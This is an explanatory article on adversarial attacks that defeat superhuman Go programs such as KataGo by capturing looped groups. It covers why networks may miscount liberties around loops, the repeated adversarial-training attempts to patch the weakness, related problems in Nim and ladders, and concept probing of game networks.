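The adversary plays like a beginner, even though by the Elo formula its 97.3% score would put it about 620 points above its opponent and make it by far the best Go player in the world. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. After more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, the cyclic adversary had a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

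Results like these are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent this cycle. The cycle also shows that the adversary had found something specific to KataGo rather than become a better Go player than it.

The adversary's search modeled its human opponents as if they played like KataGo, which is one weakness of this test. The researchers doubt that modeling the humans more accurately would have helped much, because their adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

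### A person can do it too

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo and the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. In the other game he still captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, an open-source Go program separate from the chess engine Leela, when each used 100,000 visits.

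Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 a nine-stone handicap, which meant the bot started with nine extra stones on the board. A professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone. By move 141 Pelrine had surrounded the bot's loop, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved it. The bot never did, and it resigned after he captured the loop.

Beating KataGo by ordinary means is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, and he needed a two-stone handicap to do it. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that the game lasted nearly five hours and that Shin won by 4.5 points. He then won the three-game match 2–1, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The comparison with Pelrine's games is only rough because the versions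 of KataGo and the playing conditions differed.

Pelrine's wins also show that the error isn't limited to one exact arrangement of stones. He followed a plan that he could adapt to each opponent, and a person could hardly have reproduced the attack from one game to the next if it had depended on such an arrangement.

### Other Go programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but the researchers also tested it against Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, both at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a beginner would normally have almost no chance of winning even one game.

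The low rates don't show that the other programs evaluate loops much better. The adversary's search still predicted replies using KataGo, so different moves could spoil its plan even if the opponent's evaluation missed the danger. Pelrine, who could adjust to his opponent's moves, won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all follow AlphaZero's general design, so their shared weakness could come from their training, their type of network, or both.

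### Why the loop is an evaluation error

The passing exploit depends on how a computer counts stones that people would agree are dead, but in the cyclic attack the adversary actually captures the group, and captured stones leave the board under any rules. The loss is often around 100 points, too much for any scoring convention to reverse.

Separating the evaluation from the search is harder. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. A search that followed the right line that far would have found the loss, so the failure looks partly like a horizon effect.

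KataGo evaluated the position again on every turn as its loop was being surrounded. If only the search had been at fault, the value head's estimate of KataGo's winning chances should have fallen once the loop was surrounded and short of liberties. Instead, KataGo often continued to predict a near-certain win until the capture was one move away, when even a tiny search can find it. A human player can see much earlier that the group is lost. The attack also still works against far larger searches, and although KataGo's developers later added cyclic positions to its training, a retrained adversary could still win with them.

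The cyclic group therefore has all four marks of a blind spot. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the program's network counts some of a cyclic group's liberties more than once.

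## How a network may miscount around a closed loop

Wu's explanation starts with how information moves through a convolutional network, the kind that KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used. A typical layer computes new values for each point on the board from the old values of that point and the eight points around it. Information can move only one point per layer, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. Wu compared this to the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

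### Counting liberties by passing messages

Whether a group survives often depends on how many liberties it has, and these may lie far apart. Wu suggested that the network counts them by passing running totals from stone to stone along the group. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total from one side and pass the result to the other.

This method works in a row of stones. Suppose a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of 3 from the east and 1 from the west. It sends 3 + 1 = 4 to the west and 1 + 1 = 2 to the east. Its count for the whole group is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and every other stone in the row also gets 5, provided no liberty touches two of the stones. The method also works when the row branches, as long as the branches never rejoin.

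On a loop the method breaks down, which is easiest to see by following only the messages that travel one way round. Let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let mᵢ(t) be the total at that stone after t steps, starting from zero. Then

mᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ + mᵢ₋₁(t − 1).

In a row, the first stone has nothing before it, so the totals stop growing once its message has reached the far end. A loop has no first stone. On a ring of 12 stones with 3 liberties between them, the total is correct after 12 steps and then keeps growing:

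| Steps | Total at each stone | True number of liberties |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 36 | 9 | 3 |

A group with three liberties may be three moves from capture, while one with nine usually has plenty of time. Loops in real games are often longer than 12 stones, but the networks are deep. The largest Leela Zero network has 40 blocks with two convolutional layers each, enough for information to travel around a 30-stone loop more than twice.

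A correct method would have to label each message with where its liberties came from, or record which parts of the loop it had already covered. Wu thought this would use more of the network's capacity, be harder to learn, and hardly ever help, because large loops are so rare in self-play. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, by contrast, come up constantly, and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

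This arithmetic shows how a simple method would fail, but it isn't evidence that KataGo uses that method. Each layer has its own weights, so the network doesn't have to repeat the same addition 36 times. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general picture, but not in the details.

KataGo also receives liberty counts as part of its input, so it can't just be miscounting empty points. Wu expected networks to track something closer to what he called fighting liberties, the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move. Capturing the group then takes three moves, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can differ between fights on the same board, and a ko can make it not a whole number. A network would have to compute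 this number itself, and could still double-count it around a loop.

### Why eyes would mislead more than liberties

Wu advised researchers to look at eyes before liberties. A group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, and this holds in almost all the training games. A network can therefore learn that a count of two or more means the group is safe. If a loop has one eye and the network counts it again the second time around, a group that may be about to die looks permanently safe.

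A high liberty count is less decisive than a low one. A group with many liberties but no eyes is dead if every opposing group around it has two eyes, because the opponent can fill the liberties one by one. Since the meaning of a count of nine depends on the rest of the board, and training includes few examples of very high counts, different networks may respond differently to an inflated count.

Eyes would also be easier to study, because a network only has to count to two. Wu reported that the same misjudgement seemed to affect eyes in all his tests. Double-counted eyes would fit KataGo's extreme confidence in these games. But Wu's tests looked only at the networks' outputs, so they can't show that an eye count is circulating inside the networks.

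### What changes when the loop is broken

The best evidence that the loop matters comes from breaking it while changing almost nothing else. Wu compared positions in which a group surrounds enemy stones. KataGo consistently misjudged the surrounding group when it linked back to itself, but the error disappeared when Wu broke the link and kept the enemy stones surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the group's liberties were inside or outside the loop.

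The team that trained the cyclic adversary made similar comparisons with even smaller changes. They swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones in a position they had composed, and changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. Neither change affected which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best moves were, and neither changed the score by more than one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently.

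The researchers then compared the network's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A KataGo layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the loop was intact. The same channels stood out in both pairs of positions and, more faintly, in a third pair where the loop group was alive. They did not stand out in a control pair, where the loop was already broken and the researchers changed a stone that didn't matter.

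In a second comparison, the researchers gave the same cyclic position to the original network and to a later version that had trained on such positions. The two networks' activations were similar up to about layer 11 and diverged strongly from about layer 21. In layer 26, the channels that differed most were the ones that had responded to the loop. Training on cyclic positions had apparently changed the same part of the network that breaking a loop affects.

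This fits Wu's hypothesis, because a message needs many layers to travel round a large loop. This would also fit any other judgement that forms late in the network. The researchers cautioned that the channels in layer 26 may not be the root cause, since the activations had begun to diverge earlier. They didn't alter these channels to test whether KataGo's evaluation would change, so the channels could be a by-product of the error.

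KataGo can also misjudge a large group's liberties when there is no loop. The adversary's earlier strategy mostly captured groups that weren't cyclic, but unlike the attack on loops, it failed against search. A loop seems to make the error much more persistent.

### A Go program built on a transformer

Wu had found the same misjudgements in four independently trained programs, but all four used the same type of network and the same training method. To separate these two factors, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer. The transformer divides the board into two-by-two patches and connects them all directly, so information no longer has to travel step by step around the loop.

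Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch on self-play games. They estimate that with 65,536 visits per move, it plays at roughly the level of the best human professionals or slightly above. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after an opening pattern that had also troubled earlier Go programs.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. It again won by capturing a loop, but it tended to put a smaller group inside the loop and crowd the rest of the board with stones. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* also describes a game in which Pelrine beat the transformer with a cyclic attack.

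Tseng and colleagues doubt that adding a few layers to the 16-layer transformer would make a difference, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would. If the network were too shallow to analyse a whole board, it should do better on smaller boards, where there is less to analyse. But the retrained adversary still won on 13×13 boards, and the researchers composed an 11×11 position with a loop that the transformer misjudged even with 512 visits.

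Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network by the same method as a control. It too was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the weakness that adversary found isn't peculiar to transformers. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They take this as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

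"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" concludes that convolution isn't the cause of the cyclic vulnerability. Its result shows that a network can have the vulnerability without convolution, but convolution could still play a part in KataGo's case, because the two kinds of network could fail for different reasons. A transformer could also make the same counting error. Attention connects every patch of the board to every other patch, but the network still has to work out which stones belong to the same group, and that depends on a chain of links between neighbouring stones. If it learned to follow those links step by step, it could count part of the loop twice. Nobody has traced the counting inside either network.

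After the transformer result, Wu replied to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, with an explanation that doesn't depend on the type of network. Fights around a loop come in a vast number of kinds. The loop may be large or small and may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and either side may have a ko to fight. Ordinary races to capture large groups vary just as much, but self-play covers those reasonably well. Wu thinks too little of what the network learns from ordinary races carries over to loops, so it makes errors even in fights that people find simple.

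This keeps half of his original explanation. He had blamed convolution combined with a shortage of examples, and the shortage applies to a transformer too. It also means that the particular loop an adversary exploits reveals little, because an adversary has no reason to look for other weaknesses once it finds one that wins.

### Combining convolution and a transformer

Transformers can take in the whole board at once, but they seem worse at picking up local patterns. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested several networks on a 9×9 board against four older KataGo networks. A purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games, and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best design, from a family of hybrids called ResTNet, alternated two convolutional blocks with one transformer block and won 60.8%.

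For the full 19×19 board, the researchers built a hybrid with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, and compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The researchers tested both networks on positions from 24 games that the adversary's creators had published, each with a loop already on the board. They played each position 30 times, for 720 games per network.

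| Measure | Convolution only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of games in which the attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Mean squared error in predicting who owns each point | 2.58 | 1.07 |

The second row comes from an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The worst possible error is 4. A network that always output 0 would have an error of 1 on points that one side ends up owning. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong about these positions. The hybrid did much better, but its average error was still about as large as if it had always output 0. It may have judged some positions well and got others badly wrong.

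The drop from 70% to 24% is large, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against the hybrid. They reused the one trained against KataGo, and a pure transformer had also looked fairly safe against that adversary until the adversary adapted. The hybrid and transformer tests aren't directly comparable, because the hybrid's games began with a loop already in place. Still, 24% is probably a lower limit on how often an attack adapted to the hybrid would succeed. Some of the improvement may also come from better play in general, since the hybrid won 60.9% of ordinary games against a set of KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%.

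KataGo has since moved to transformers, and training with the new models appears to be going well, according to a notice of 15 September 2026 on its training site. The attacks described here all targeted older networks. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

### Reading a ladder across the board

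A ladder is another pattern in Go that depends on distant stones, but it doesn't form a loop. The attacker reduces a group to one liberty, the defender extends the group to gain a second, and the attacker takes one away again. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the ladder's path, the group can connect to it and escape.

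Beginners quickly learn to read ladders, but Go programs have long had trouble with them. Many programs, including KataGo, work out ladders with separate code and feed the results to the network. Leela Zero's network receives only the positions of the stones, yet it can judge simple ladders. In 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a ladder breaker, its policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

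One channel, number 118, accounts for most of the network's response to a ladder breaker. Activation patching tested this by copying the channel's activations in the first five layers from a run on a board with a ladder breaker into a run on the matching board without one. This produced 79.9% of the change in log probability that a real breaker would have made, lowering the typical probability of continuing the ladder from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced only 15.7% of the change.

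The signal also appears almost as early as the network's design allows. In Leela Zero, information can travel two points per block in each direction, so in one example it needed at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the start of the ladder. Channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards by then. A convolutional network can evidently carry information a long way without garbling it, which suggests that distance alone isn't the problem on a loop.

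However, this is a much narrower skill than counting liberties around any shape. Leela Zero has separate mechanisms for ladders that run in different directions. Channel 118 also responds in nearly the same way when the stones are changed so that there is no ladder, so it seems that the channel detects a stone in a certain place and other parts of the network recognize ladders. The experiment used only two starting lengths of ladder, because Leela Zero was much less reliable on shorter and longer ones. Strong players see in advance how a ladder will end and rarely play it out, so long ladders are rare in training games.

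Ju and colleagues tested ladders on a larger scale, noting that ELF OpenGo's developers had found their program struggled with them. To measure how much information about ladders each of their 19×19 networks already contained, they froze the network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the defender would escape. On 166,500 ladders from human games, the prediction was right 59.15% of the time for the convolutional network and 80.01% for the hybrid.

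Half of the ladders in the collection ended in escape, so always giving the same answer would be right about 50% of the time. The convolutional network did only slightly better, though the scoring counted every unsure prediction as wrong. Direct links between distant points seem to help with both ladders and loops. The hybrid was still wrong about one ladder in five, although each ladder has an exact answer that a short program can often find by following the moves.

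### Parity and the game of Nim

In the game of Nim, the exact rule for winning is simple but very hard to learn from the results of games. Two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The rule is to write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win.

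With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the count looks like this:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The middle column is odd, so the player to move can win. Taking two objects from the heap of 3 leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even.

Parity, meaning whether a total is odd or even, is difficult for a network to learn because it depends on every digit. Changing any one digit changes the answer, and knowing all the digits but one is no better than knowing none. The network therefore has no partial answer to refine, whereas in chess it can start from a rough count of material, which already predicts the winner fairly well.

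Small errors also add up quickly. If a network reads each of n digits wrongly with probability ε, independently of the others, its answer about their parity is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ) / 2.

With 20 digits and an error rate of 5% per digit, that comes to 56%, barely better than tossing a coin.

Zhou and Riis, in *Impartial Games* (2022), found that programs trained like AlphaZero have great difficulty learning Nim, especially on larger boards. They attribute this partly to self-play. While a program still plays badly, the wrong side often wins its training games. In chess or Go, a network can learn useful patterns despite this noise. But in separate experiments, they found that even a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network no better than chance at judging the parity of a moderately long string.

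The programs never became strong at large games of Nim, so their failure there isn't a blind spot in the sense used for KataGo. It also has a different cause from the trouble with loops. A network can play Go superbly without judging large loops correctly, because they hardly ever come up. In Nim, the parity rule decides every position, yet the programs don't learn it even with plenty of practice.

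## Rare positions in self-play and attempts to train on them

KataGo may misjudge loops because it has had hardly any practice with them, whereas programs fail at Nim despite plenty of practice. KataGo's own scores influence which positions its self-play games reach.

If a program scores a kind of position too low, the moves that lead there get few visits and the program rarely plays them, so no results come in to raise the score. If it scores a kind of position too high, it heads towards such positions, which ought to produce corrections. But the opponent is the same network and makes the same mistake, so it may never exploit the error. When both players treat a loop as safe, neither attacks it, and the result of the game agrees with the wrong score. The random noise in self-play helps little, because it changes single moves, while surrounding a loop can take more than 100.

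### How little a rare loop weighs

In a discussion of the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that large loops that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in less than 0.1% of games. He added that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

A rough calculation shows how little such games affect training. Suppose one game in 1,000 contains a dangerous loop and the loop is on the board for a fifth of that game, so it appears in one position in 5,000. Suppose also that the value head predicts +0.98 for the loop's owner each time and the owner always loses. The squared error on each of these positions is (−1 − 0.98)² = 3.92, close to the maximum of 4, but together they add only 3.92 / 5,000, or about 0.0008, to the average loss.

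Ordinary positions have a much larger total error, most of it unavoidable. When each side wins half the games from a position, even a perfect prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1. If the average squared error over all other positions is 0.5, the loops account for about 0.16% of the loss. A tiny improvement in ordinary positions would reduce the loss as much as eliminating the blind spot. Even this overstates the pressure to learn about loops, because it uses Wu's upper limit of 0.1% and assumes the owner always loses.

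KataGo's current training run had produced more than 95 million games by July 2026, so even 0.1% of them would be more than 95,000 games. But if KataGo does double-count liberties around large loops, training on the other games would not correct the error, because the same counting method works in them.

### The gift

KataGo also gives away two stones for nothing because it ignores a rule against repeating positions, an error that involves no loop or long calculation. Most rule sets include this rule, called superko, to prevent endless games. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier board, while situational superko forbids it only if the player to move next would also be the same.

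The simplest form of the gift needs three neighbouring points in a row:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | empty | KataGo | empty |
| KataGo adds a stone | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| The adversary captures both | empty | empty | adversary |
| KataGo wants to recapture | empty | KataGo | empty |

The last board is the same as the first, so positional superko forbids the recapture. Situational superko would allow it, because the other player is now to move. KataGo gains nothing by starting the exchange under either rule, since at best it restores the original board. When KataGo can't recapture, the adversary may gain the second eye that a dead group needs to live.

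*Positional adversarial training*, a collection of game records from the team behind the attacks, describes one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, harmlessly. At move 344 it offered two more, next to a large dead adversary group that already had one eye. The adversary captured them and gave the group a second eye at move 347. KataGo repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

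Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, with 6% of the computing power used to train that network. The adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits.

Wu's explanation is that the choice of superko rule almost never matters. The shape is fairly common, but the moves usually come in a different order, so recapturing doesn't repeat an earlier board. Wu found that changing the superko rule didn't change the network's raw predictions in the gift positions. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and missed the rare exception. KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but it can mark the recapture only after the two stones are captured.

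This makes the gift attack the cleanest example of an error caused by scarce data. The stones are close together, so information doesn't have to travel far, and the whole mistake takes two or three moves, so it isn't far beyond the search horizon. Because the mistake is so short, search can correct it more easily, and the attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more. It therefore only partly meets the requirement that a blind spot survive added search.

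Pelrine copied the attack successfully when KataGo used one visit, but several human attempts failed at 256 and 512 visits. KataGo's developers added gift positions to its training in February 2024. By May the same adversary's win rate had fallen to 0% over 200 games.

### Training on one opening or one problem

Starting self-play games from chosen positions is an older remedy that has worked on narrower problems. One was that Go programs used to misplay Mi Yuting's flying dagger, an especially complicated joseki (a standard sequence of moves in a corner).

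KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks trained partly on positions from human games and other outside sources, which made up 5–10% of the data. Some served only as starting points for self-play. Others came with a hint, a good move that the search might overlook and that the program had to examine more deeply. The program still played every game itself, so it learned from the results rather than copying the moves.

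The developers hoped that these networks handled the flying dagger much better, but warned that they might be slightly weaker in ordinary self-play. They suggested this was because the networks had to learn shapes that rarely came up in games against themselves. The same trade-off makes a rare loop not worth learning, and a developer who judges networks only by self-play results would be inclined to reject the fix.

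The fix seems to have lasted. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the team that trained the cyclic adversary wrote that the flying dagger and ladders had once been widespread weaknesses, but that players could no longer use either to beat programs like KataGo consistently because developers had created specific countermeasures.

KataGo's developers went much further for Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famously difficult Go problem. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, about 70% of the self-play games in a special training run began from positions in this problem. About a sixth of those began from the problem's starting position, and the rest from later positions taken from human solutions and from lines the program preferred. The other 30% were ordinary games, to keep the network good at normal play. The developers hadn't been sure that a program could learn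 the problem, because large fights and unusual shapes were known weaknesses.

Both projects had an obvious place to start, because the flying dagger begins with the same few moves in a corner and the problem has a single initial position. A dangerous loop, however, has no standard opening and can form almost anywhere on the board.

### KataGo's seeded games

Since December 2022, KataGo's main training run has started some self-play games from positions with a loop already on the board, initially 0.08% of games according to Tseng and colleagues. Wu wrote these positions by hand, based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. He added more as online players found other dangerous loops, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

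Within two months, Wu reported dramatic changes in the network's predictions for many loop positions, and the predictions were still improving. He took this as further evidence that loops had been very rare before. If they had already occurred in 0.1% of games, an extra 0.08% wouldn't have doubled the number of such games. The network may also have learned more from the seeded games than from ordinary games with loops, because many seeded games began with the attack already under way.

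By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*. But the researchers then trained that adversary further against the new network, and it started winning again. It had moved the loop from a corner of the board to the middle of one side. KataGo's training continued, and the researchers repeated the test on two later networks:

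| KataGo network | Time since seeding began | Newly trained adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Not yet begun | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |

KataGo used 4,096 visits in all these games. The first adversary is the original one. Wang and colleagues estimate that training it took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put the share at 10% because they use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

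The adversaries differed in how they trained and for how long, and one with a high win rate may just have happened to find a better attack. The rising win rates since May 2023 therefore don't show that KataGo was becoming more vulnerable. The table does show that more than a year of seeding had not removed the weakness. The 9% figure overstates the compute needed for the last attack, because it includes the training of the earlier adversaries that attack was built from. The final stage took 293 days on a V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of KataGo's total.

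Each repair worked against the attacks it targeted. After Wu added positions from the December 2023 attack, the win rate of the adversary behind it fell from 65% to 3%. Unlike the original adversary, this one had built nearly the same shape inside the loop every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that seeding had left fewer ways to win, so the adversary had to be more exact.

Pelrine's experience only partly fits this. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the December attack against KataGo at 512 visits. But when he tried the May 2024 adversary's strategy, which uses a larger loop, on the same December network at 4,096 visits, he won after two failed attempts.

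KataGo began training a larger series of networks in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because that would have required changes to their software. KataGo's training site announced another very strong, larger network in April 2026. That summer the Go-analysis service AI Sensei adopted one of KataGo's new transformer networks and, in *Transformers are here*, reported fewer misreadings of complicated fights. AI Sensei didn't mention loops, and better reading in ordinary fights doesn't establish that the newer networks can resist an adversary trained against them.

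### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to wait for someone to find each new attack before he could add it to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process by alternately training a victim and an adversary, starting with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained until it could beat the latest adversary, then the adversary trained against the improved victim.

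The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. This gave it far more exposure to the attack than KataGo's seeding did. The victim also faced the adversary from the start of each game, so it could learn to prevent a loop as well as to rescue one.

After nine rounds, the victim could usually beat every adversary it had trained against, given at least 16 visits per move. But the researchers had kept training the ninth adversary, which the victim had never trained against. This adversary won 42% of its games even when the victim used 65,536 visits per move. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the victim, counting all earlier rounds for both.

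The adversaries in the nine rounds were closely related, since each began where the last one stopped. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained another adversary, starting from a version of the original that had not yet learned to attack loops. It could practise only against the final victim, so it couldn't build on the weaknesses of the earlier ones. It still learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of its games at 512 visits with 5% of the victim's computing power. Unlike the ninth adversary, it rarely won against much larger searches.

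This adversary gets the victim to build a loop that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally secure because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect at the other point. The adversary surrounds the loop and then threatens to split one of the joints. The victim connects, as it would in almost any other game, but this fills the loop's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures everything on the next move. The victim could have prevented this by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

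The nine rounds also weakened the victim's ordinary play. In games with 4,096 visits on both sides, the original network beat the final victim 66% of the time, a difference of about 115 Elo.

Finding attacks took much more compute than defending against them. Over the nine rounds, the adversary's training took 5,114 days on a V100 processor and the victim's took 282, about 18 times less. In the last round, they took 1,005 and 85 days. Tseng and colleagues still conclude that the attacker has the advantage, since each defence they tried was beaten by a new attack that took less compute than the victim's whole training. But a defender who already has a copy of an attack can usually stop it with a small fraction of the compute used to find it. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually make a program secure, but this would require a way to produce attacks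 with much less compute.

### Why a repair doesn't spread

All nine adversaries captured loops, but in different ways. The first put a small living group inside the loop, and the second put a very large group there. The fourth to sixth built up their own territory first and let the victim cut off part of it. Later adversaries added kos, and the ninth settled on a small diamond of stones.

These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can defend against every version by capturing the group inside the loop before the loop itself is captured. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could do this virtually every time. After training on each version, KataGo's networks could handle it but not the next one.

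This fits Wu's view that loop fights come in too many kinds for self-play to cover. Ten features of a fight with only two possibilities each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If 0.08% of a million games start from loop positions, that is 800 games, fewer than one per combination. A network that generalized fully from some kinds of loop fight to the others wouldn't need to train on every kind, but the results suggest that KataGo's networks generalize only partly.

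Another participant in the discussion with Wu imagined a different problem, in which a convolutional network that can't recognise loops in general learns to defend against them in one corner, forgets this when the adversary moves to another, and so on indefinitely. The adversary of May 2023 did move its loop to a different part of the board. In the nine-round experiment, the victims could still beat the old adversaries, but this wasn't much of a test of forgetting because games from every earlier round stayed in the victims' training data.

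Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, especially since their transformer had it too. A program that only plays an equally strong opponent with the same habits may settle on a way of judging groups that neither player has reason to challenge. The researchers suggest training against a population of different strategies, an idea related to the diverse AlphaZero teams, but didn't test it on loops.

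### Steering self-play towards mistakes

Researchers can write starting positions only for errors they have already found. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a change to MCTS that steers chess self-play toward positions the network misjudges, without a list of known weaknesses.

On the player's own turns, the search works as usual. On the opponent's turns, it follows the usual formula for only a few visits, then fixes the share of visits each reply has received. From then on, it picks replies at random in those proportions, even if one turns out to be much better than the others.

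Suppose the limit is five visits. Four go to a natural reply that leaves the player at +0.5, and one goes to a refutation that leaves the player at −1. An ordinary search would give the refutation more and more visits, and the move's value would fall towards −1. With the proportions fixed, the value stays around 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.2, so the player may choose the move even though it works only if the opponent misses the refutation. The adversaries trained against KataGo work similarly, because their search samples replies from KataGo's policy head.

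Joshi tested the method on an existing version of Leela, with 1,000 visits per move and 100 games at each setting. Most games were draws with ordinary search, but with a limit of five visits, decisive games were about as common as draws, a mix that Joshi considers good for training. AlphaZero gets variety by choosing moves more randomly, which weakens its play. Joshi found that his method played up to 70 Elo better than ordinary search under conditions suited to producing training games.

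Joshi also estimated that "interesting" positions, such as those with trapped pieces or long-term sacrifices, were 20 to 30 times as common. He based this figure on a quick look through the games rather than a count using a fixed definition. He suggests that a program trained this way might need only hundreds of thousands of games instead of tens of millions, and might be harder to exploit. But he only proposed a full training run, so there is no direct evidence yet for either benefit.

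The method also depends on search to reveal the network's mistakes. It favours positions where the player's longer search finds something that the opponent's shorter search misses. If a fortress scores +7 at every depth, or a loop looks safe until the move before its capture, both searches may return the same wrong score, and the method would then not lead self-play to visit those positions more often.

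## What concept probes find inside game networks

Games and searches can show that a network misevaluates a loop or a fortress, but not what goes wrong inside it. The network may not represent that a position is blocked, or it may represent this but give it too little weight in the final score. One way to investigate which is happening is to use concept probes, which are simple models trained to detect a human concept in a network's internal activations.

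### How a probe works

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed AlphaZero's chess network for about 200 concepts.

1. Define the concept as a function c(x) that gives a number for every position x. For "the player to move has both bishops", c(x) is 1 if that is true and 0 if it isn't. Other concepts are numerical, such as a score for king safety. McGrath and colleagues took 93 functions from the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8 and wrote the rest themselves.
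2. Run the network on many positions and record the activations z of one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, counting each block as one, with 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations in each.
3. Fit a linear model, g(z) = wᵀz + b, that predicts the concept from the activations. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed. For numerical concepts, the fitting minimises

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − c(xₙ))² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|).

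4. Test the probe on positions that played no part in the fitting.

The first term in step 3 rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises large weights and pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the 16,384 activations. Without this penalty, the probe could fit accidental patterns in its training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its output into a probability.

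The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. At 0.75, the typical error is half what guessing the average would give. Yes-or-no concepts have a similar scale, on which 50% accuracy scores 0 and 90% scores 0.8.

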